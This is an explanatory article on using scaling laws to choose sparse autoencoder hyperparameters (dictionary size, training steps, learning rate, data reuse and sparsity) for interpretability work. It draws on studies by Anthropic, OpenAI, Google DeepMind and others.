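# Scaling Laws for Choosing Sparse Autoencoder Hyperparameters

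## What a sparse autoencoder costs to train and what a scaling law predicts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few parts drawn from a very large set. Researchers hope that a person can look at one of these parts and work out what it stands for. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs.

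An SAE for a large model may need millions of features, and training one is expensive. Before the run, researchers must choose hyperparameters such as the number of features, the length of training and how strongly to encourage sparsity. A bad choice can waste the whole run. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic began using scaling laws to make these choices. They trained many small SAEs, fitted curves to their losses, and extended the curves to the large run they planned.

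### Why a model might hold more features than dimensions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The numbers a layer produces for a token are called activations. Many SAEs work on a set of activations called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads this sum and adds its own output to it.

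The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, while a single MLP layer (the part of each block that processes tokens one at a time) typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

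A neural network would quickly run out of dimensions if every concept needed its own. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can get around this limit. They trained tiny networks to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones along overlapping directions, an arrangement the paper calls superposition. Overlap makes one active feature look like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare features seldom coincide, and a nonlinearity can filter out faint noise. They cautioned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and superposition remains a hypothesis for full-size language models. This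 hypothesis is the main reason for building SAEs, because if features share dimensions, reading the dimensions one by one will not reveal them.

### The autoencoder and its loss

Take an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $d$ numbers in it. The SAE has $F$ units, called latents, with $F$ much larger than $d$. (Anthropic's papers call them features, which invites confusion with the concepts inside the model that the latents are meant to capture.) The first layer, the encoder, computes a weighted sum of $\mathbf{x}$ for each latent, adds a bias, and sets any negative result to zero. That last operation is the ReLU:

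$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i)$$

The second layer, the decoder, holds one direction per latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's activation and adds everything up to get a reconstruction:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i$$

With that many latents, a good reconstruction alone would mean little. The loss therefore has a second term that charges for activity. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, training minimises the average over tokens of

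$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \|\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i\|$$

Here $\lambda$ is the L1 coefficient. The penalty includes the decoder norm because training could otherwise divide every latent's activation by ten and multiply its decoder direction by ten, which would cut the penalty tenfold without changing the reconstruction.

Raising $\lambda$ makes an SAE sparser but increases its reconstruction error. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives results for SAEs with 131,072 latents on the residual stream of a four-layer model. At $\lambda = 2$, about 82 latents were active per token and the normalised reconstruction error was 0.095. At $\lambda = 5$ the figures were 33 and 0.163, and at $\lambda = 10$ they were 9 and 0.255.

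The effect of these coefficients depends on the size of the activations. If every activation doubles, the squared error quadruples but the penalty only doubles, so the same $\lambda$ penalizes half as strongly relative to the error. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a suite of open SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports that raw activation norms can vary over several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. Anthropic multiplies each dataset by a single constant so that the average vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, which gives a coefficient of 5 the same meaning across models.

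Even after normalising, one cannot know in advance how many latents a given $\lambda$ will leave active. The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations of the surviving latents, because it penalises magnitude. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) avoids both problems with an activation function called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. Training then uses squared error alone, and $k$ sets the sparsity directly. The drawback is that every token gets exactly $k$ latents, however simple or complicated it is, which the paper calls probably suboptimal.

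Direct control of sparsity makes scaling curves easier to fit. Anthropic reports cases in which training an L1 autoencoder for twice as long with half the latents changed the error and the penalty by less than 1% but cut the number of active latents by 30%. Sparsity is still hard to control with newer penalty methods. JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold and zeroes anything below it, relies on a penalty to set the overall sparsity. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, used JumpReLU on cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict the outputs of many layers at once. They found that sparsity stalled above its target and that tuning the penalty took repeated training runs.

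### What a run costs

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put the cost of training a network at roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. An SAE has $d$ encoder weights and $d$ decoder weights for each latent, so about $2dF$ parameters. Over $T$ training tokens the compute is roughly

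$$C \approx 6 \times 2dF \times T = 12\,dFT$$

and $T$ is just the number of training steps times the batch size. With $d$ and the batch size fixed, cost grows with latents times steps.

An SAE with 100,000 latents, trained on activations with 4,000 dimensions, has 800 million weights and takes 4.8 billion operations per token to train. Anthropic's default of 200,000 steps, at 4,096 tokens each, comes to 819 million tokens and about $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations. An SAE with ten times as many latents takes ten times as much compute to train on the same number of tokens, and a hundred times as much if it also trains on ten times as many tokens.

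Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 tokens for an SAE with 131,072 latents in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. They trained SAEs of that width on 8 billion tokens, or nearly two million batches, which takes about a day at that speed. Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, 256 times as many. If training time grew in proportion to the number of latents, training an SAE of that size on the same number of tokens would take more than eight months on those eight chips, assuming it fit on them.

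Trial and error is impractical at that size. Trying five values each for the number of latents, the number of steps, the L1 coefficient and the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) would take 625 combinations. Better engineering reduces the compute by a constant factor. Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips the arithmetic for inactive latents, which in theory cuts compute by up to a factor of six, but the encoder still has to score every latent on every token to determine which are active. Their largest SAE had 16 million latents, split 512 ways across processors, and they did not have enough compute to train it to convergence, the point where more training stops helping appreciably.

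The formula also leaves out the compute needed to run the language model over all that text and produce the activations. Gemma Scope used about 20 pebibytes of stored activations and more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. For its successor, Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters. Many training runs can reuse the stored activations. Lieberum and colleagues estimated that keeping them on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, which makes a sweep over many small SAEs more affordable than it sounds.

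### Power laws, and how they go wrong

A power law ties two quantities together through a fixed exponent. For loss $L$ and compute $C$ it reads $L = aC^{-b}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log L = \log a - b \log C$$

which is a straight line with slope $-b$. Plot the runs on axes where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same amount, and a ruler will do for the forecast. Every doubling of $C$ multiplies the loss by the same factor, $2^{-b}$. The exponents tend to be small. For language models, Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.076 for the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. Halving the loss that way would take some nine thousand times as many.

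Often the loss cannot fall all the way to zero, and the law needs a constant: $L = aC^{-b} + e$. The constant $e$ is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain at any scale according to the fit. It bends the line, and the bend is easy to miss in small runs. Imagine a constant of 0.1, plus a remainder that starts at 0.8 and halves with each tenfold increase in compute. Runs at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute have losses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. On log-log axes those three points look nearly straight, especially with a little noise. Lay a ruler through the first and the last, and it predicts a loss of 0.033 at a million units. The true value is 0.11, more than three times as high. (The OpenAI fits improved substantially once they included such a constant.)

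A good fit over the observed range is weak evidence about a point far outside it. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their own laws had to fail at some scale, because the law for compute eventually predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed. They very roughly estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) reviews more than 50 studies and warns that such laws do not always carry over to other architectures and training strategies.

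### Where the method comes from

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) made scaling laws a planning tool for language models. It recommended using most new compute to train larger models, with the optimal number of parameters growing as $C^{0.73}$, where $C$ is the training compute. Tom Henighan, who co-authored that paper, later co-authored Anthropic's study of scaling laws for SAEs.

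Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with more than 400 models and got an exponent of about 0.5. With a thousand times more compute, the optimal model would be about 155 times larger under the first rule but only about 32 times larger under the second. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the discrepancy to the earlier runs' learning-rate schedule, which was the same regardless of training length and so made short training look worse than it was. The earlier runs were also mostly smaller, and the trend curves slightly at larger scales.

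Their formula for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters after $T$ tokens was

$$L(N,T) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{T^{\beta}}$$

where $E$ is the irreducible loss. On a fixed budget the product $NT$ is fixed, so a larger model sees less text. The second term falls as the third rises, and somewhere between the extremes lies the compute-optimal choice, the one with the lowest loss for that budget. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best $N$ grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. The two exponents turn out to be nearly equal, which is why, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays roughly constant. In an SAE the number of latents plays the part of $N$ and the number of training steps the part of $T$, though nothing guarantees that the exponents will match.

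### The procedure

Carried over to SAEs, the method runs as follows.

1. Choose a loss, and fix the L1 coefficient or $k$ that goes with it. Losses under different L1 coefficients are not comparable, so the coefficient cannot vary within a sweep.
2. Train many small SAEs with different numbers of latents and training steps, holding the other settings still.
3. At each level of compute, find the run with the lowest loss. In one of their analyses Hoffmann and colleagues did this for nine budgets, fitting a parabola to the losses at each budget and taking the bottom of the valley.
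4. Fit power laws to those winners: one for the loss against compute, one for the best number of latents, one for the best number of steps.
5. Extend the lines to the budget of the large run and read off its settings.
6. Train the large run, and see whether its loss lands near the line.

The smaller the test runs are relative to the final run, the more compute they save. Thirty runs at a thousandth of the final budget use 3% of it in total. But smaller runs also mean extrapolating the fitted lines further. The largest of Hoffmann and colleagues' nine compute budgets was $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, and they extrapolated to the budget of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, which was nearly 200 times greater. They then used that much compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, which beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

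That check was possible because people had independent ways to tell whether one language model was better than another. Anthropic had no such gold standard for SAEs and used the training loss as a proxy. If a large run's loss matches the scaling law's prediction, that confirms only the forecast about the loss, and the latents still have to be evaluated separately.

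## Allocating compute between dictionary size and training steps

Anthropic first tried the procedure on a small four-layer transformer for its April 2024 update. It trained SAEs on the residual stream after the third layer, with a loss of squared error plus five times the L1 penalty. It varied the number of latents and the number of training steps, and kept the learning rate, batch size and other settings fixed.

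The coefficient of 5 is a judgement call, but the team found qualitatively similar results with other weightings, and also when they tracked the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations. They expected the details to change with the model, the layer and the optimiser settings, and acknowledged that tuning the learning rate jointly with the other two settings might change the trends.

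A month later Templeton and colleagues published the same kind of analysis in their work on Claude 3 Sonnet. With the best split at each compute budget, loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, and the best numbers of latents and training steps grew roughly as power laws. Latents grew somewhat faster than steps, though the researchers warned that this might change at higher budgets.

### Deriving the split

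Power laws for the best split follow from a simple assumption about the loss. Suppose that an SAE with $F$ latents, after $S$ training steps, has a loss of the form that Hoffmann and colleagues used for language models:

$$L(F,S) = E + \frac{A}{F^{a}} + \frac{B}{S^{b}}$$

The second term is the price of having too few latents, and the third is the price of stopping too early. Compute is $C = cFS$, where the constant $c$ covers the batch size and the dimension of the activations. Substituting $S = C/(cF)$ leaves a function of $F$ alone:

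$$L = E + A F^{-a} + B \left(\frac{cF}{C}\right)^{b}$$

As $F$ grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The minimum lies where the two changes cancel:

$$a A F^{-a-1} = b B \left(\frac{c}{C}\right)^{b} F^{b-1}$$

Solving for $F$, and then for $S$, gives

$$F^{*} = G\left(\frac{C}{c}\right)^{\frac{b}{a+b}}, \qquad S^{*} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{c}\right)^{\frac{a}{a+b}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{aA}{bB}\right)^{\frac{1}{a+b}}$$

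The two exponents add up to one because the budget is the number of latents times the number of steps. The exponent for latents has $b$ in its numerator because, if $a$ is small, extra latents reduce the loss only slowly, so their number has to grow fast to keep up with the gains from longer training. Templeton and colleagues found that the number of latents grew faster than the number of steps, which under this formula means that $a$ is smaller than $b$.

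If, for example, $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$, the optimal number of latents grows as $C^{0.6}$ and the optimal number of steps as $C^{0.4}$. With 100 times the compute, the best SAE has about 16 times as many latents and trains for about 6 times as many steps. The part of the loss above $E$ falls as $C^{-ab/(a+b)}$, or $C^{-0.12}$, so 100 times the compute reduces it by about 42%.

Small departures from the optimal allocation barely increase the loss. With the same made-up exponents, an SAE with twice the optimal number of latents and half the optimal number of steps has only 1.5% more removable loss, which about 13% more compute would offset. When the allocation is off by a factor of ten, the removable loss is 18% higher, and offsetting it takes nearly four times the compute. A fit that is accurate to within a factor of two is therefore good enough for planning.

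Because the valley is flat, its lowest point is hard to find. A little noise in the losses can shift the apparent optimum a long way, and the fitted exponents shift with it. Runs with nearly the same loss can also produce quite different SAEs. In some cases, Anthropic used fewer latents and trained longer, and got a much sparser SAE at almost the same loss. Gao and colleagues call this whole approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs, because a larger dictionary makes low error easier to reach.

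### What the laws set for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. They chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and they chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there. They used scaling laws to set the number of training steps for the 34-million-latent run. They also used them to narrow the range of learning rates, then tried several values in that range and kept the one with the lowest loss.

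The three dictionary sizes are exact powers of two, so they were presumably rounded from the values on a fitted curve. The rounding does no harm because loss changes very little near the optimum.

The scaling laws could not be used to choose the L1 coefficient, because the loss would always be lowest at a coefficient of zero, which removes the penalty that makes the SAE sparse. Anthropic's team wrote in its April update that it ultimately picks the coefficients that give the most useful features for later analysis. For Sonnet, the team again used 5, though Templeton and colleagues wrote that other coefficients or objectives might well be better.

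In all three SAEs, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead.

Outsiders cannot reuse these fits or work out how far the 34-million-latent run lay beyond the runs in the sweep, because Anthropic does not disclose Sonnet's size, omits the units from some plots, and does not report the scaling-law exponents.

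The forecast's accuracy is also hard to judge. Templeton and colleagues write that larger SAEs reached lower losses "as predicted by scaling laws", but in discussing the laws they give no predicted loss to compare with the achieved one. Almost any fit would have predicted that a larger SAE trained with more compute reaches a lower loss. A sharper test would compare two large SAEs trained with the same compute, split differently between dictionary size and training steps.

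### The learning rate

Templeton and colleagues used a single learning rate when they swept over the number of latents and training steps. They then took the best settings at several compute budgets and swept the learning rate at each. The best learning rate fell roughly as a power law in compute, and they extrapolated this trend to choose rates for the larger runs.

Doing this in two stages saves a lot of compute, but it may distort the first stage's results. If the best learning rate falls as the compute budget grows, no single rate suits both the smallest and largest budgets. Runs with a poorly suited rate will perform worse than they could have, which skews the slope of the fitted curve and perhaps the recommended split between dictionary size and training steps. Kaplan and colleagues' fixed learning-rate schedule caused a similar problem for language models.

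*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a similar fall in the best learning rate for a language model with 208 million parameters, trained on between 10.4 billion and 166.4 billion tokens. The best rate was proportional to the number of tokens to the power −0.32, so it roughly halved with every tenfold increase in data. Predictions of each point from the others were off by 1.5% on average. This is encouraging for extrapolating learning rates, but only the data grew in this sweep, whereas the dictionary also grew in Anthropic's.

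### Later versions of the practice

Anthropic's January 2025 update still varies both the learning rate and the number of steps "based on scaling laws", but nearly everything around them had changed. The SAEs now used JumpReLU, and a new sparsity penalty replaced the L1 term:

$$\lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\left(4\, f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \|\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i\|\right)$$

The tanh function levels off at one, so a strongly active latent adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty approximates the number of active latents. The default learning rate rose from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2 \times 10^{-4}$, and the batch size rose from 2,048 or 4,096 to 32,768.

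The 2024 fits are very unlikely to hold unchanged under the new recipe, which uses a different loss and a larger batch size. At the new batch size, the old default of 200,000 steps would come to 6.6 billion tokens instead of at most 819 million. The new recipe also raises the sparsity penalty gradually over the whole run, while the old recipe reached the full penalty after the first 5%. Halfway through a long run, the penalty is only at half strength, so a researcher can't treat the result at that point as a short run and must train separately for each training length in a sweep.

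Improving the training method can matter as much as how compute is split. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that starting an SAE's weights near real data points instead of at random cut the number of active latents by about 17% and the error by about 4% in an SAE with 524,000 latents. In the made-up example above, correcting a twofold mistake in the split gained only 1.5%. After a change like this to the training method, a curve fitted to earlier runs will also predict worse results than the next run achieves.

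Anthropic also used the sweep to compare methods. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) studied crosscoders, which are SAE-like networks that read from and write to several layers at once. They compared one crosscoder spanning an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs, one per layer. To make the comparison fair, they swept the number of latents and training steps for both methods and compared the best results at each compute budget, since either method might have been far from its best settings at an arbitrary size.

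The crosscoder had a much lower loss than the separate SAEs for the same total number of latents, but did worse for the same compute. At large budgets, it needed about twice as much compute to match them. When Lindsey and colleagues counted active latents across the whole model, the crosscoder did much better, because the separate SAEs represent the same feature again in many layers. The sweep made the comparison fair, but did not establish which of these measures matters.

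By 2025 the rules had become looser. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They increased the number of training steps slightly more slowly than the number of latents, and lowered the learning rate roughly as one over the square root of compute. They described these rules as "rough best-guess estimates based on prior experiments, and not precise scaling laws".

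The first rule is consistent with the Sonnet result. In the derivation above, the best number of steps grows as $F^{a/b}$, which is slightly slower than $F$ when $a$ is slightly smaller than $b$. Under the second rule, the learning rate falls to a tenth of its value for every hundredfold increase in compute.

On Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues had to raise the sparsity penalty as the transcoders grew, because otherwise the number of active latents gradually increased. They aimed for a few hundred active latents at most, a target they chose by looking at which settings gave interpretable results. Changing the penalty with size undermines the usual procedure, because the runs no longer lie on a single loss curve.

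Google DeepMind scaled dictionary size and training data less evenly for Gemma Scope. According to *The Geometric Wall* (2026), a study of how SAE scaling varies between layers, the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens at widths up to 16,000, 8 billion at widths from 32,000 to 524,000, and 16 billion at a width of a million. From 16,000 latents to a million, the dictionary grew by a factor of about 64, while the training data grew only by a factor of 4.

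### Steps and unique data

In all of Anthropic's sweeps on Sonnet, more steps also meant more data, because each SAE went through its dataset once. A researcher can instead add steps without adding data by storing a smaller set of activations and training the SAE on it repeatedly, which saves disk space and forward passes through the language model.

In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) measured how much activations can be reused during training. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, with an average of 32 active latents per token. The grid covered four dictionary sizes (16k, 32k, 64k and 128k), three training lengths (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activations) and eight buffer sizes. The largest buffer held enough activations for the SAE to see each one only once. The smallest held 1/128 as many, so the SAE saw each one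 128 times.

Repetition has a hard limit. If a feature occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens, a buffer of $U$ independent samples misses it entirely with probability $(1-p)^U$. A feature that occurs once in ten million tokens is missing from about 14% of 20-million-token buffers and from practically no 160-million-token ones. Replaying the buffer cannot bring in a feature that it lacks. (Tokens from the same text are not independent, so this is only a guide.)

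The smallest buffers lowered explained variance. With 128 million presentations and 16k latents, one million unique activations gave 0.580, compared with 0.639 when all the data was fresh. Larger buffers helped, but the gains soon flattened out. At 1.28 billion presentations, the 16k dictionary came within 0.005 of its best score with only 20 million unique activations. The number needed doubled with each doubling of the dictionary, reaching 160 million at 128k. Storage fell by a factor of 8 to 64 across the whole grid, with the smallest dictionary dropping by a factor of 64, from 9.54 tebibytes to 153 gibibytes.

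To fit a law, Koriagin and colleagues converted repeated data into an equivalent amount of fresh data. If $R = N/U - 1$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, with $N$ the total number of presentations, the effective count is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right]$$

Here $R^{*}$ sets how quickly repeated data loses its value. A repeat is nearly as good as new data when $R$ is much smaller than $R^{*}$, but the effective count levels off at $U(1+R^{*})$ when $R$ is much larger.

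Letting $R^{*}$ shrink as the dictionary grew, from about 24 at 16k latents to about 8 at 128k, improved the fit. By the formula, 20 million activations replayed up to 1.28 billion presentations are equivalent to about 460 million fresh ones for the 16k dictionary, but only about 180 million for the 128k one.

With $D$ for dictionary size, the full law is

$$\text{EV} = E_\infty - A D^{-\alpha} - B N_{\text{eff}}^{-\beta}$$

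where EV is explained variance. This is the same form as the loss in the derivation, turned upside down, with $\alpha = 0.486$ and $\beta = 0.477$. For fresh data, the allocation rule then gives an exponent of 0.495 for latents and 0.505 for tokens, so 100 times the compute means about ten times as much of each. The Sonnet sweep favoured latents slightly. The gap between 0.486 and 0.477 is too small to count as a contradiction, especially as the model, the loss and the learning rates were all different.

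The published scores also permit a direct look at the trade-off, since several pairs of settings have the same product of latents and presentations. The best explained variance for each setting was:

| Smaller dictionary, 1.28 billion presentations | Larger dictionary, 640 million presentations |
|---|---|
| 16k latents: 0.653 | 32k latents: 0.680 |
| 32k latents: 0.681 | 64k latents: 0.700 |
| 64k latents: 0.703 | 128k latents: 0.711 |

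The larger dictionary did better in every comparison, even with half the training. Its lead shrank from 0.027 to 0.008, as one would expect when approaching the optimal allocation. If the goal is explained variance, most of these SAEs had too few latents for their compute.

Replay also reduces the compute a run needs, because the language model processes less text. A full forward pass through an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 16 billion operations per token, while training on that token takes about 0.8 billion for a 16k SAE and 6.4 billion for a 128k one. With fresh data throughout, the language model therefore uses most of the compute. At the buffer sizes above, replay would cut total compute about 16-fold for the 16k SAE, but less than threefold for the 128k one. These figures are idealised, and Koriagin and colleagues did not time complete runs.

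### How well the data law predicts

Koriagin and colleagues tested the law on held-out parts of the grid. When they fitted it to the shortest and longest training runs, it predicted explained variance at the middle length with a typical error of 0.003. This tests only interpolation, and planning a large SAE requires extrapolating to a dictionary bigger than any in the sweep, so they also fitted the law to the three smaller dictionary sizes and used it to predict explained variance at 128k.

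Extrapolating the law to the held-out 128k dictionary worked at 1.28 billion presentations but got worse at shorter training lengths, where that dictionary was still undertrained. The sweep's smaller dictionaries had mostly had enough training, so they provided little information about undertrained ones. This failure is worrying because researchers who are short of compute are likely to leave their biggest SAEs undertrained. A real plan may also involve extrapolating much further than this test did, since the held-out dictionary was only twice as large as the largest in the fit.

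Even inside the grid, the law gives only a rough guide to buffer size, because its typical error of 0.0048 is about as large as the 0.005 tolerance that defines "good enough". It gave the right buffer for half of the twelve combinations of dictionary size and training length, and one twice as large as necessary for the other half, so its errors here were on the safe side. The storage saving also depends on the tolerance. For the 128k dictionary at 640 million presentations, halving the tolerance cuts the saving from eightfold to fourfold.

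The general pattern of fast gains followed by a plateau also appeared in an early and a late layer of Llama, in three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. On the other layers and models, the fitted curve kept its shape, but its levels had to be refitted. All those checks used 32k latents, so they don't test whether the exponent for dictionary size carries over. The training text made some difference. At the same tolerance, Python code needed 40 million unique activations and mathematical text needed 80 million.

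Explained variance measures only reconstruction, so Koriagin and colleagues also ran 24 of the SAEs through SAEBench, which tests how useful an SAE's latents are. None of the scores dropped sharply at the recommended buffer size. Scores on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept, hardly changed with buffer size.

Automated interpretability scores, which are based on a language model's explanations of what each latent responds to, were high throughout. But at 32k latents, it took 160 million unique activations to come close to the best score, four times the buffer size indicated by explained variance. Feature absorption, a failure in which a specific latent activates in place of a more general one on some inputs, got worse with more varied data in the 32k and 64k dictionaries. These differences were small, and the main grid has only one run per setting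 and no error bars, so some of them may be due to the random seed.

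## Dictionary size, sparsity and the error that remains

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published their scaling study in June 2024, a month after Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained TopK SAEs, whose loss is reconstruction error alone, on GPT-2 small and on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture, up to GPT-4 itself. They used one layer of each model, three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five sixths of the way through the others. An error of 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the average activation.

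For GPT-4, the lowest error at each compute budget followed

$$L = 0.09 + 0.056\, C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A billionth of that compute gives an error of about 0.41, and a hundred-thousandth gives about 0.24. Each tenfold increase removes about 18% of the error above 0.09, so halving that part takes nearly 4,000 times the compute. The smallest SAEs did not fit the trend.

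### Is it fair to compare dictionaries of different sizes?

Gao and colleagues doubt that a law like this is a sound way to choose a dictionary. People want a language model for its predictions, so a lower loss means a better model at any size. But they want an SAE for its latents, and reconstruction is only a means of getting those.

More latents also make a low error easier to reach. Specifying which 32 latents are active takes about 522 bits if the dictionary has a million latents ($2^{20}$) and about 650 bits if it has 16 million ($2^{24}$). The larger SAE can therefore pass more information through the same number of active latents, whether or not those latents are meaningful. An infinitely large dictionary could have a latent for every possible activation, so it could reconstruct every activation perfectly with $k = 1$ without explaining any of them.

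Anthropic's loss adds a charge for activity, which looks like an answer to this objection. It does stop an SAE from buying a lower error with ever more active latents. But an active latent costs the same in a dictionary of a thousand as in a dictionary of a million. The penalty also obeys the triangle inequality:

$$\sum_i f_i\, \|\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i\| \;\geq\; \Big\|\sum_i f_i\, \mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i\Big\|$$

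The two sides are equal when a single latent produces the whole reconstruction. The infinite dictionary therefore incurs the smallest possible penalty for any given reconstruction, and it minimises Anthropic's loss as well as OpenAI's. A fixed compute budget still limits dictionary size, because a larger dictionary gets fewer training steps, but this limit rises as budgets grow.

Milder versions of the problem may arise in practice. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes conditions under which an SAE keeps lowering its loss by using more latents for common features it already represents.

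### Training to convergence

The alternative is to train each dictionary until it stops improving. This gives roughly the lowest error that a dictionary of that size can reach with a given training method, regardless of compute. That error also depends less on training details. Batch size and gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update) substantially changed the loss at a fixed compute budget but had little effect on the loss at convergence.

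The number of tokens needed to converge grew as about $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of latents. At the GPT-4 rate, a dictionary twice as large needs about 1.6 times as many tokens. Since compute is proportional to latents times tokens, the compute needed to converge grows as $n^{1.65}$, and a dictionary 16 times larger needs nearly 100 times as much.

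This trend cannot continue forever. Each token trains only a few latents, so if tokens grow more slowly than latents, the training signal per latent shrinks towards zero. The trend also fits awkwardly with Anthropic's result that the best number of steps grows almost as fast as the number of latents. If both held indefinitely, a compute-optimal run would eventually train well past convergence, which makes no sense. (The two teams used different models and losses, so the clash may not be real at the sizes they tried.)

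The largest learning rate at which training converged fell as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the dictionary size, so quadrupling the dictionary size halves that rate. The best rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for a fixed compute budget. These fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because Gao and colleagues tried only a coarse set of learning rates and the number of tokens to convergence depends on the rate.

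Training to convergence shows what each size can achieve but not which size to choose, and the last stretch of training brings little improvement. Gao and colleagues would ideally stop somewhere between the compute-optimal point and convergence, but they give no formula for where. Their series of converged runs omits the 16-million-latent SAE, which had not converged after 40 billion tokens.

### The joint law

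For GPT-4 SAEs at convergence, Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to both dictionary size and sparsity:

$$L(n,k) = 0.607\, k^{0.26}\, n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} + 0.267\, k^{-0.085}$$

Here $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second depends only on $k$ and is the irreducible loss.

At $k = 32$, $\ln k$ is 3.466 and the formula becomes

$$L(n, 32) \approx 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.199$$

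Increasing the dictionary from $2^{20}$ to $2^{24}$ latents lowers the first term from 0.157 to 0.100 and the total from 0.36 to 0.30. Two thirds of that 0.30 is irreducible. Both totals are extrapolations, since the published plot of the fit covers dictionaries of about 10,000 to 100,000 latents.

The same calculation at $k = 128$ shows how much sparsity matters:

| Active latents | Error with $2^{20}$ latents | Error with $2^{24}$ latents | Irreducible part |
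|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

By this formula, quadrupling the number of active latents in a million-latent SAE reduces error more than making the dictionary 16 times larger. The larger dictionary would take nearly 100 times the compute to converge, while the extra active latents would add comparatively little compute. But they also give a person four times as many parts to interpret on every token, so error alone is not enough to choose $k$.

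Error falls faster with dictionary size $n$ when more latents are active (larger $k$). The exponent of $n$ rises from 0.16 at $k = 32$ to 0.22 at $k = 128$. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the exponent also rises with $k$, from 0.12 to 0.18, for SAEs trained on text embeddings of scientific abstracts.

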